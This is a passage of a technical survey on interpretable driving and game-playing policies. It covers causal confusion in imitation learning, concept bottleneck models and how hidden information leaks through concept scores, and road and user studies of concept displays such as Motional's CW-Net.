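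The car being explained also makes its choices inside the simulation, so if the simulator uses the car's real planner, the result is evidence about the planner as well as the traffic. The result is still based on correlations across the simulated continuations, so two things that usually happen together can be hard to separate. The explanations agreed with those of experts, and participants rated them at least as highly as explanations written by people. Both results show that the explanations are sensible, but it is harder to show that they match the planner's calculation.

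### When a driving network learns the wrong cause

Driving networks that learn by imitation can mistake an effect of braking for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian. An otherwise identical network trained with the dashboard covered learns to brake for the pedestrian instead, and it drives well.

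A causal model of the traffic would correctly show that braking prevents a collision with the pedestrian, but that would be the wrong explanation of why the first network brakes. A faithful explanation would cite the light. This would look absurd to a passenger, but an engineer would learn from it exactly what to fix.

The dashboard is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues also produced the effect in five control tasks and games by adding the previous action to the network's input. In the video game Pong, the network given the previous action predicted the expert's moves better on recordings it had not trained on, but scored lower when it played. They found the same pattern in earlier driving results by Wang and colleagues, from a simulated city in the game GTA V. A network that received the car's past positions matched the recordings better than one that didn't. When the two networks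 drove, the one without past positions went almost twice as far and had about half as many collisions.

To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act with any subset of its inputs by randomly blanking out the others. They then let it act with different subsets and used the rewards to estimate which inputs helped. Their version of Pong has 30 inputs, and so about a billion subsets, so the method scores each input separately instead of trying every combination. In two of the simpler tasks, it recovered most of the lost performance within tens of trial runs. In a variant, an expert labels the situations where the network's action depends most on which subset it uses, but this did not work in the video games.

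The chosen subset of inputs is a causal graph of the policy itself, since an input that the network never receives can't affect its action. This avoids the main objection to action influence models, but when the inputs come from images, they no longer have human-readable names. In Pong, they are 30 numbers that another network learned to extract from the screen. To find out what these numbers represented, the researchers varied the ones the method had rejected and looked at the reconstructed images. The ball and paddles stayed in place while the printed digit showing the previous action changed, so the method had kept the right information. De Haan and colleagues tested their solution only in simplified settings like this one, not in realistic driving.

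Recent driving systems still have the problem. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes planners that receive the car's speed and motion alongside the scene, so they can continue the current motion without interpreting the scene. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), a model can achieve competitive driving results from the car's motion and the route alone. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists several remedies, including randomly hiding the car's past motion during training and using reinforcement learning with rewards that penalise the wrong associations.

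A planner with this shortcut could display a correct map showing a pedestrian, yet slow down only because the car was already slowing down. The map and the driving would both look right, but erasing the pedestrian from the camera images, as in Manalu and colleagues' second experiment, would reveal the shortcut.

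## Concept bottlenecks in policies and information leakage, 2020–2025

Madumal and colleagues' causal graphs describe how StarCraft II works, but their agent chooses its actions without using them. In a concept bottleneck model, the part that makes the decision receives only the readable concepts. DeepDriving has this structure, with a hand-written controller at the end. Concept bottleneck models usually replace the controller with a second neural network, and developers can train such a model for any task if they have labelled examples of the concepts. However, a network that learns to produce concepts can also learn to encode other, hidden information in them.

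### Three ways to train a bottleneck

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) was the first systematic study of a design in which one network, g, estimates concepts c from an input x, and a second network, f, predicts the answer y from those estimates. Versions of this design existed by 2009, but end-to-end networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested it on grading arthritis from knee x-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had assessed, such as bone spurs, and on identifying 200 species of bird, using 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

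Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts, while f learns to predict the answer from the true concepts. The two networks meet only after training.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, in the same way. Then f learns from g's estimates, so it can adapt to g's errors.
- **Joint:** both networks learn together, by minimising task loss + λ × concept loss.

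The weight λ sets how much the accuracy of the concepts counts. As λ approaches zero, joint training turns into ordinary training without concepts.

| Training | X-ray grading error | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

The x-ray error is a root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3. The bottleneck did not increase this error, probably because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. It reduced accuracy on birds, though joint training recovered about two-thirds of the loss. In another test, the researchers gave each species a typical background in training and changed the backgrounds for testing. The network without concepts misidentified 63% of the birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models.

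### Overwriting a concept

Because f receives only the concepts, a person can correct one while the model is running. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that value, and f recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing estimates with true values. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, as expected, because its second network had trained on true values.

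Koh and colleagues found that a joint model trained on x-rays with a weight of λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when it received the true concepts, and that its concepts no longer matched their labels well. The same weight worked well for birds, so a weight that works for one task may be too low for another.

In the bird task, overwriting was also awkward because the second network in the sequential and joint models receives raw scores with no upper or lower limit, so no score represents complete certainty. The researchers therefore set a corrected concept to a score near the top or bottom of the range seen in training.

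### Adding a reward

To turn a concept bottleneck into a policy, Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, replaced the task loss with a loss based on reward:

L = L_RL + λL_C

L_RL is the loss of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and L_C is the total error of the concepts. Grupen used PPO, a common algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, and called the combination ConceptPPO. Groups of agents played games about cooking, capturing flags and cleaning a river. Their concepts included other agents' positions and orientations, and the games supplied the true values for training.

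Grupen trained ten policies at each of nine concept-loss weights between 0.01 and 10. With weights up to 0.5, ConceptPPO earned about as much reward as ordinary PPO in every environment. Performance fell at weights above 0.75, and at 5 or more it dropped to zero in all but the simplest kitchen, because the concept loss outweighed the reward.

Overwriting concepts revealed how the agents worked together. In one kitchen, Grupen erased everything each agent had estimated about its teammate. The reward collapsed for a pair in which one agent cooked and the other served, but didn't change for a pair that worked separately. When Grupen erased the cooperating agents' concepts one at a time, the reward fell only when the erased concept was the teammate's orientation. New agents trained without that concept came to depend on whether the teammate was holding soup.

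Grupen takes this as evidence that the agents rely on brittle conventions, but the orientation scores may instead have carried extra information about the teammate. Grupen showed that the drop was not just a reaction to unfamiliar scores, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. The same doubt applies to the conclusion that the concepts were sufficient because ConceptPPO matched PPO. That follows only if nothing else passed through the bottleneck.

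In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) instead openly let information bypass the concepts. Alongside the concept layer, their policy can have a residual layer, a set of unlabelled numbers that also affect the decision. Without it, the concepts must contain everything the agent needs to choose its action, which the researchers call a strict assumption in practice.

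### Objects, relations and a decision tree

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, report that Zabounidis and colleagues' agents performed competitively, trained more stably and needed less experience. They left unlabelled numbers out of their own agents, SCoBots, to keep them understandable. A SCoBot plays Atari video games through a series of readable steps:

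1. It lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as type, size, colour, and current and previous position.
2. Fixed formulas turn these properties into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A decision tree chooses the action from the relations and, where needed, the properties.

Decision trees are hard to train directly from rewards, so Delfosse and colleagues first trained a small neural network with PPO to choose actions from the same relations, then fitted a tree to imitate it. The tree then plays the game, so its rules are the actual policy. In a skiing game, one rule moves the skier right if the horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

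The relations matter more to the trees than to neural networks, which can compute distances themselves. Without the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games, while the neural version did noticeably worse in only one.

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the agent should move its paddle to meet the ball. The tree showed a SCoBot choosing its move from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, while largely ignoring the ball. Delfosse and colleagues found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay, and that the heights of the two had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

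To check this, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both the SCoBot and ordinary deep agents that play from the screen image then scored no better than random play. Saliency maps had not revealed this problem in the deep agents, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of an agent that plays properly.

To correct the SCoBot, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from its list of objects and trained it again. The new agent could play with the opponent visible or hidden. In ordinary Pong it averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for the uncorrected SCoBot and 16.4 for the deep agent. These differences are small relative to the variation between runs, so the correction did not measurably reduce performance.

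Such corrections can lower scores in other games. In Boxing, the SCoBot with the full list of concepts averaged 97.1 points and the deep agent 90.3, but the SCoBot with a list shortened by hand averaged 69.0. The shortened list left out the boxers' previous positions and speeds, among other things, and the agent may have needed that information.

Experts can also use the concepts to write extra rewards. In the skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues rewarded the agent for its position relative to the flags, and it learned to stop between them. Adding a reward for speed fixed this. The final agent averaged −6,530 points, compared with −23,004 for the deep agent and −4,336 for a human.

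The comparison with deep agents favours the SCoBots because they read the objects' positions almost perfectly from the game's memory. Delfosse and colleagues simulated a poorer detector by hiding 5% of objects and shifting the rest by a few pixels. Performance dropped noticeably in only one game, but they ran this test on the neural version, not the trees. They also note that scores drop if a learned detector replaces the game's memory after training.

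### A score that contains more than its label

With leakage, the numbers contain information that their labels don't describe, even if the rule that uses them is sensible. In Pong, each number measured exactly what its label described, and the problem was the rule.

Suppose a car's driving policy uses only one concept, "pedestrian ahead", scored between 0 and 1. The car approaches a junction while a pedestrian is crossing on the far side. It should stop if the light is red, but if the light is green, it should roll forward and give way to the pedestrian beyond the junction. The right action depends on the colour of the light, which the concept doesn't describe.

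Joint training can make the pedestrian score also carry information about the traffic light. For example, when a pedestrian is present, the score might be 0.91 if the light is red and 0.93 if it is green. The second network learns to stop below 0.92 and roll forward above it. The car behaves correctly, and its display correctly shows a pedestrian in both cases. But a passenger who concludes that the car stopped because of the pedestrian is wrong, since it stopped because the light was red.

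The usual concept loss barely penalizes hiding the light's color in the pedestrian score. When a pedestrian is present, the loss is −ln(score), which is 0.073 for a score of 0.93 and 0.094 for 0.91. If half the lights are red, the hidden signal adds an average of 0.011 to the concept loss, compared with always giving 0.93. Without the signal, the second network can only assign a 50% chance to each action, for a task loss of −ln(0.5) = 0.693. The signal therefore reduces the total loss unless λ, the weight on the concept loss, is above about 64. Using scores of 0.929 and 0.930 would make the added concept loss even smaller.

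Checking the concept's accuracy won't reveal the problem. With a cut-off of 0.5, the estimate is right every time, because both scores count as "yes".

Overwriting the concept now has a dangerous side effect. Suppose the light is red and an engineer raises the pedestrian score from 0.91 to 1, intending only to confirm that there is a pedestrian. The second network treats any score above 0.92 as a green light, so the car drives through the red light.

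Sequential training removes part of the incentive to leak information, because the first network never learns from the task. But its concept scores still vary with the image. If the pedestrian score happens to be slightly higher at green lights, the second network can learn to use the difference. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) constructs a simple case with three mutually exclusive concepts and a task whose decision boundary cuts across them. Knowing the right concept isn't enough to determine the answer in this case, but a continuous score can also carry information about where an example lies within the concept.

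Independent training gives the second network only true concept values, so it cannot learn a hidden code. The drawback, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), is that this network first receives imperfect estimates when the model is in use. The paper regards sequential training as a compromise and says that joint training often gives the best predictions but risks leakage.

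### Looking for hidden information

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by training arthritis models with a bottleneck of only one concept, using each of the ten concepts in turn. They compared each model with a network that received the true value of the same concept. Without leakage, the model should have done no better than that network, apart from small differences.

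| Input to the prediction | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With only one concept, the joint models did much better than the true value of that concept allowed, and nearly as well as with all ten, so their single score must have carried other information about the x-ray. This leakage isn't visible in the last column, because with all ten concepts the true values give the lowest error. Leakage can therefore go unnoticed in a model with a complete list of concepts, although such a model also needs it less.

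Grupen tested ConceptPPO by replacing all the agents' concept estimates with true values at every step of the river-cleaning game. If the policy depended on information hidden in those estimates, this should have lowered the reward. Grupen reports only "a very slight decrease", without a figure, and concludes that some leakage exists but that the agents mostly learned the concepts faithfully.

The test makes severe dependence on leakage unlikely in that game. But true values also correct the agents' mistakes, which should raise the reward and could hide part of the loss. The test could also overstate this dependence, since a policy may do worse simply because it has never trained on perfect values. The result doesn't answer the question about orientation in the cooking game, where Grupen did not run this test.

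In the simplest kitchen, Grupen also kept the reward from influencing the concept network, which approximates sequential training. The agents earned about the same reward, which suggests that they did not need a code shaped by the reward, though their continuous scores could still have contained useful extra information.

### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the training objective. The concept loss requires each score to contain enough information to predict its concept, but does not prevent it from containing more. A score could even encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss.

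They measure leakage by choosing a hidden factor n that isn't on the list of concepts. One small network learns to predict n from the true concepts c, and another from the concepts together with the model's scores z. The measure is the share of the uncertainty about n that the scores remove:

[H(n | c) − H(n | c, z)] / H(n)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the junction example, the light is equally likely to be red or green, so H(n) is 1 bit. Knowing that there is a pedestrian does not reduce this uncertainty, but knowing whether the score is 0.91 or 0.93 removes it. Leakage is therefore 100%, even though the concept is 100% accurate.

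In experiments on MPI3D, a set of images of objects, ordinary concept bottleneck models predicted every concept perfectly, but their scores also leaked information about hidden factors. The scores removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about a hidden factor that mattered to the task and 7.4% of the uncertainty about one that didn't.

Almudévar and colleagues' remedy adds a penalty for anything in a score that its concept can't predict. They set a target for each raw score, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. During training, the model adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, and the penalty is

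(score − target)² / 2

multiplied by a weight that the developers choose.

The raw scores for 0.91 and 0.93 are 2.31 and 2.59. Because of the noise, the second network could guess the light correctly from such a small gap only about 55% of the time. To be right 98% of the time, it would need a gap of 4, for example a score of 1 at red and 5 at green. Each score is 2 away from the target, so the penalty is 2²/2 = 2. Knowing the light reduces the task loss by at most 0.693, so with a penalty weight of 1 the signal no longer reduces the total loss. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty would be only 0.2, so the signal would reduce it.

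### What the remedies cost

A simpler remedy is to round each concept score to 0 or 1 before the decision. Scores of 0.91 and 0.93 both become 1, so the difference between them can no longer carry information about the light. A jointly trained network might still encode extra information by mispredicting an unimportant concept, but that would lower the measured concept accuracy.

Almudévar and colleagues compared ordinary bottleneck models with their own and with a model that uses rounded concepts and learns how they depend on one another. They deliberately left some useful information off the concept lists.

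| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strong penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strong penalty | Accuracy, rounded concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% | 24.2% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% | 75.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% | 89.9% |

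On the first two sets, both remedies reduced accuracy to about the same low level. This suggests that the listed concepts support only 25% to 30% accuracy, and that the rest of the ordinary models' accuracy came from leakage. Almudévar and colleagues say the loss shouldn't count against their method, since it reflects less reliance on hidden information. That is reasonable for judging an explanation, but developers couldn't put a car on the road after such a drop and would have to add the missing concepts.

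On the three sets of photographs, both remedies reduced accuracy by only a few percentage points. But the penalty hardly reduced leakage on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs, so it doesn't guarantee a bottleneck free of leakage. The researchers acknowledge that removing all the hidden information is difficult when images vary a lot.

A low leakage figure can also be misleading. With a weak penalty on Shapes3D, leakage fell to 2.5% while accuracy stayed at 100%, far above what the concepts seem to support. The scores must still have carried useful information, perhaps the answer itself, that the measure missed because it covers only the hidden factors the researchers chose to test.

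The remedies made corrections more reliable. When researchers overwrote several concepts with their true values, ordinary models sometimes made more errors, whereas models with rounded concepts or the penalty generally improved if the concepts were informative.

Rounding works less well for quantities such as the distance to the car ahead. A car can't follow traffic smoothly if its distance estimate is rounded to the nearest 10 metres, but if the estimate includes centimetres, the last digits can carry a hidden signal. The penalty can be used for such quantities because its target can be proportional to the true distance. SCoBots avoid the problem by calculating distances with fixed formulas, although this requires accurate object positions.

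A declared side path, such as Zabounidis and colleagues' residual layer, should reduce performance the least, because it lets the policy use information that the concepts don't capture. In the junction example, the "pedestrian ahead" score could stay at 0.93 while an unlabelled number changed with the light. An engineer would then see that something other than the pedestrian had made the car stop, but not what.

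The side path can also duplicate a concept. Koh and colleagues point out that if the side path carries information about the pedestrian, setting "pedestrian ahead" to zero doesn't remove the pedestrian from the decision. They suggest training the side path to exclude what the concepts already contain. As future work, Almudévar and colleagues propose a separate variable for useful unlabelled information. None of these researchers compared rounding, penalties and side paths on the same policy, so their relative drawbacks in driving remain unknown.

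For the car at the junction, the best remedy is to add "light is green" to the list of concepts. This requires more labels, but the policy no longer needs to encode the light in another concept's score. A leakage test can find the missing concept only if someone thinks to test for the light.

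## Concepts in driving networks and studies with drivers, 2020–2025

Labels such as "traffic light is green" have been available for real street scenes since 2020. Researchers first trained driving networks to predict these labels as reasons for an action, then tried to make the action depend on them. Motional, which develops driverless taxis, later tested such a system in a real car while a safety driver watched the concepts on a display.

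### Reasons predicted beside the action

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, built the BDD-OIA dataset from 22,924 five-second video clips. They chose busy scenes, each with at least five pedestrians or riders and more than five vehicles. Online workers marked which of four actions were possible and which of 21 reasons applied.

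| Action | Reasons |
|---|---|
| Move forward | Green light; following traffic; clear road |
| Stop or slow down | Red light; traffic sign; car, person, rider or other obstacle |
| Turn or change lane to the left | No lane on the left; obstacle in the left lane; solid line on the left; car is in the left-turn lane; light allows the turn; car in front is turning left |
| Turn or change lane to the right | The same six reasons, for the right |

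Some of the reasons in the last two rows explain why the car can't move over. Several actions can be correct in the same scene, because a driver who went straight might also have been free to turn.

The network detects objects in the last frame of each clip, selects the ten that seem most relevant, and combines them with features of the whole scene. It then gives a yes-or-no answer for every action and every reason. Training minimises

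L = L_A + λL_E

where L_A is the total error on the actions, L_E is the total error on the reasons, and λ sets how much the reasons count.

Xu and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed labels and false ones. The network scored 0.675 with λ = 0, when it learned only actions, and 0.734 with λ = 1. The gain was largest for left turns and lane changes (from 0.419 to 0.630), which had few training examples, and smaller for moving forward (from 0.783 to 0.829).

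The network's final layers compute the action and the reasons from the same features, but the action doesn't depend on the reasons. The network could therefore output "stop" with "green light" as the only reason. Training it to predict reasons did improve its choice of actions, as training on other auxiliary outputs can.

The network also predicted the reasons much less accurately than the actions. Its reasons scored 0.422 on the same measure, and only 0.208 when each of the 21 reasons counted equally, which suggests that it did badly on the rare ones.

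Some of the labels were poor too. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows a scene that is labelled "traffic light is green" although no traffic light is visible, and that has no label explaining why the car should slow down. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) removed duplicates and images with missing labels, which left 7,946 of the original 16,082 training images, about half.

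### A layer of 643 descriptions

In *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023) compiled 643 short descriptions of traffic scenes, some written with the language model GPT-3.5 and others adapted from an existing dataset. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, scores how well each video frame matches each description, so the scenes did not need to be labelled by hand. A second network uses the scores over time to predict the steering angle or the distance to the car ahead.

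The method was meant to explain a driver's behaviour, for example whether the gap changed because another car cut in or because the driver now preferred a different distance. The researchers tested it on recordings of mostly motorway driving and of city driving, with gaps of up to 70 metres.

| Image features | Motorway steering error | Motorway distance error | City steering error | City distance error |
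|---|---|---|---|---|
| 643 concepts | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |
| CLIP without concepts | 0.03 | 7.95 | 0.57 | 5.46 |
| Vision transformer | 0.06 | 5.23 | 3.75 | 1.31 |
| ResNet | 0.03 | 3.79 | 5.87 | 26.5 |
| ResNet with GapFormer | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

Echterhoff and colleagues call the concept model competitive. It predicted motorway distances better than the three opaque models with the same second network, but was much worse at motorway steering. GapFormer, an earlier design for adaptive cruise control, beat it in every column of the results table.

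The concepts are not a true bottleneck either, because the second network also receives the car's past speed, steering angles and distances to the car ahead. The motorway recordings have four frames a second, and the distance rarely changes much in a quarter of a second, so the last distance is a good guess for the next one. None of the reported versions used these past measurements alone, so the results don't show how much the concepts added.

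The motorway distance error fell from 0.97 with all 643 descriptions to 0.22 with 100 drawn at random. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that many of the descriptions were near duplicates, and that some signs were too small to recognise in the images. But if a random selection works better than the full list, good predictions are weak evidence that the network needed any particular concept.

To check the descriptions, the researchers showed crowdworkers short videos along with the three most frequent top-scoring concepts. In individual reviews, workers judged all three concepts correct for 23% of the city videos and 19% of the motorway videos, and none correct for 9% and 15%, respectively. On average, they judged just over half of the concepts correct. The workers assessed only whether the concepts matched the scene, so the results don't show whether the network used them.

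Even a correct concept may explain little. The model associated short gaps with "cars in the front lane" and long gaps with "a clear view" or "at night". As the researchers suggest, a driver might well keep a longer distance at night. But "cars in the front lane" mostly describes a short gap and doesn't explain why the driver keeps it. Descriptions in words can also leave out where things are. According to *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025), two other methods that link video to language fail in driving because their language models don't capture position and direction.

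### Better driving without named concepts

BDD-OIA and Concept Gridlock both used recordings, so neither network controlled a car. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) tested its method in a closed loop, but the method has no named concepts. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn tried to make a network's feature maps respond to different parts of the image, so that a person could see which regions affected the network's decisions.

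Their starting point was TCP, a network that drives from one front camera, the car's speed and route instructions. They added a diversity loss:

L_div = −Σ max(ŝ¹, ŝ², …, ŝⁿ)

Here ŝ¹ to ŝⁿ are the strengths of the n feature maps at one position in the image, and the sum covers all positions. The method first scales each map so that its values add up to a total that is larger for more active maps. Suppose two equally active maps each have a total of 1. If both respond only to the same pedestrian, the sum of the maxima is 1. If one responds to the pedestrian and the other to a traffic light, the sum is 2. Because of the minus sign, training favors the second arrangement and so spreads the maps across different parts of the image.

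The researchers ran each version five times on the same set of routes in the CARLA simulator. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions.

| Measure | TCP | With diversity loss |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 53.1% | 61.9% |
| Route completed | 88.4% | 98.4% |
| Red lights run per km | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Stop-sign violations per km | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute the extra stop-sign violations to speed. The original network drove more slowly and hesitantly, so it satisfied the simulator's stopping rule by accident more often. On CARLA's public leaderboard, which uses 100 secret routes, their network scored 70.7 and came fourth out of 31, while their own copy of TCP scored 58.6.

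The driving results are clearer than the evidence for interpretability. The researchers compared saliency maps with the positions of pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. The new maps covered 27% to 33% of these objects' area, depending on the town, compared with 6% to 9% before. But only 1% to 2% of the highlighted area lay on the objects, the same as before. The new maps therefore seem to cover more of the objects mainly because they highlight a much larger area.

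Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also report that the amount of highlighting correlated with steering at 0.12 and 0.19 for the network's two control outputs, so it accounts for less than 4% of the variation in steering in each case. A driver who sees a pedestrian highlighted can't tell from that what the network recognized the pedestrian as, or whether it would have stopped if the pedestrian hadn't been there.

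### Wrapping a planner in concepts

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues at MIT and Motional used named concepts in a real car. The work was published in *Nature* in 2026. Their concept-wrapper network, CW-Net, adds a layer that translates the internal activity of an existing deep-learning planner into probabilities for named situations, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The driver can see these on a display.

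Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and co-author of the CW-Net paper, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the final decision stage acts only on the concepts, which distinguishes them from a commentary on the planner. That would make CW-Net a concept bottleneck, unlike the BDD-OIA network, though leakage would still be possible.

This description doesn't cover every result. Kenny and colleagues also built a version in which the concepts run in parallel with the planner's choice and don't affect it. They used it in one of the three real-car events they report, the one involving a concept of closeness. The reading in that event therefore can't establish why the planner acted.

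Adding the concepts appears to have reduced performance only slightly. Tomov reports a difference of less than 1% between CW-Net and leading driving algorithms on nuPlan, a benchmark that tests planners on scenes from recorded city driving. This suggests that the concepts retained most of what the planner needed in those scenes, though a small average difference can hide larger ones in rare situations.

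### What the safety drivers learned

Motional tested CW-Net on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas, with an experienced safety operator in the driver's seat. The company used an earlier, experimental planner with known weaknesses so that there would be faults for the display to show.

In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The operator assumed that the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there, so someone who had read it would have expected the car to stop again without the cone. A better mental model here means a more accurate prediction of what the car will do, the same ability that Madumal and colleagues measured in their StarCraft II study.

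In another test, the car detected a cyclist and stopped, but the display indicated that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist. This gave the safety driver a better mental model of the car, and the driver became more cautious around the cyclist even though the car's visible behaviour was correct. Later analysis supported that caution by showing that a separate safety backup had braked the car.

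The cyclist event also limits the claim that the concepts explain the car's behaviour. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it, but in this event the backup system triggered the braking. CW-Net can explain the planner's choices, but the backup system can brake without using the concepts. A display for drivers would have to show which system is acting.

These events are good evidence that a concept display can correct a driver's false belief in a real car, but they don't show how often it does so. Even if the three events were a random sample and the display had helped every time, a true success rate as low as 37% would produce three successes in a row about one time in twenty. Events chosen because they are instructive are weaker evidence than a random sample. Safety operators also have experience that most drivers lack, and they knew the system they were testing was experimental.

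Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study with 120 people. A sample of that size allows statistical comparisons that aren't possible with a few road events, but online participants don't supervise a moving car while they read the explanations.

A warning is useful to a driver only if it leaves enough time to act. The Rundown AI's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the researchers' project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner. According to that page, drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and commercial displays would have to avoid distracting them. The concept layer also made classification errors in validation tests, so drivers can't assume every label is correct.

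The current evidence supports using these explanations in engineering tests more than in everyday driving. In MIT News, Kenny says that real-time explanations let people test the system during deployment, instead of "just wondering why the car stopped". Engineers can repeat a puzzling stop as often as necessary, as the researchers did with the cone, but a driver approaching a cyclist can't.

### Do concepts help people make decisions?

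Larger studies outside driving give reason for caution about the benefit to people. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two online experiments with members of the public. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed.

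Each participant judged ten items. The researchers chose the items so that the model answered eight of the ten correctly. They randomly assigned people to work alone, to see only the model's answer, to see its answer and six concepts, or to see both and be able to change the concepts. When someone changed a concept, the model recalculated its answer. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the bird concepts included "striped chest" and "white throat".

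| Support | Correct, emails | Correct, birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In both experiments, people who saw the model's answer and its concepts did significantly better than people working alone. However, they did not do significantly better overall in either experiment than people who saw only the answer, whether or not they could edit the concepts.

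The concepts helped people judge emails when the model was wrong, a situation that also matters for supervising a car. In these cases, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer (p = 0.047). There was no comparable significant difference for birds.

The option to edit concepts helped only in the bird task, and only among people who used it. About a third of the people who had the option never did. When the researchers excluded them, accuracy in the bird task rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone (p = 0.049). People who choose to edit may already be more attentive, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect, because the same exclusion produced no comparable gain in the email task.

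People tended to edit the concepts that the model had wrong. In the bird task, they changed 33% of these and 5% of the concepts it had right. The difference was smaller for emails, at 22% and 9%, perhaps because people agree more easily on whether a chest is striped than on whether an email creates time pressure. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when the task is difficult for people, the concepts are easy to recognise, and people actively work with them.

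Seeing concepts did not significantly change overall trust in either experiment. But people who edited the concepts gave the system lower ratings on whether it could outperform a novice than people who saw only the answer. Lower trust can be appropriate if people have just seen the system make mistakes, as it was for the safety driver near the cyclist.

Participants in both experiments chose between two answers for still items, with nothing else to watch. The experiments measured whether people classified an item correctly, while the CW-Net tests measured whether a driver understood what the car would do. The experiments therefore can't rule out a benefit for drivers. But even with only six concepts and no traffic to watch, adding a readable layer to the model's answer did not reliably improve people's overall accuracy compared with showing the answer alone.

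## Who chooses the concepts, 2024–2026

Xu and colleagues chose 21 reasons for driving actions, and Echterhoff and colleagues chose 643 descriptions of traffic. Both groups fixed their lists before training their networks. If a list leaves out something that a decision depends on, predicting the listed concepts correctly doesn't make up for the omission. Researchers have recently tried two alternatives: an algorithm that selects concepts from a longer list, and methods that find concepts in a network's internal activity.

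### When two situations look the same

Let g(s) be the list of concept values in situation s. Suppose that

g(s) = g(s′), but the best action in s differs from the best action in s′

When two situations require different actions but have the same concept values, a policy behind a concept bottleneck receives the same input in both. It therefore responds in the same way and can't be right in both. More training doesn't change this. The policy can distinguish the situations only through leakage, where the concept values carry information beyond the concepts they are meant to represent.

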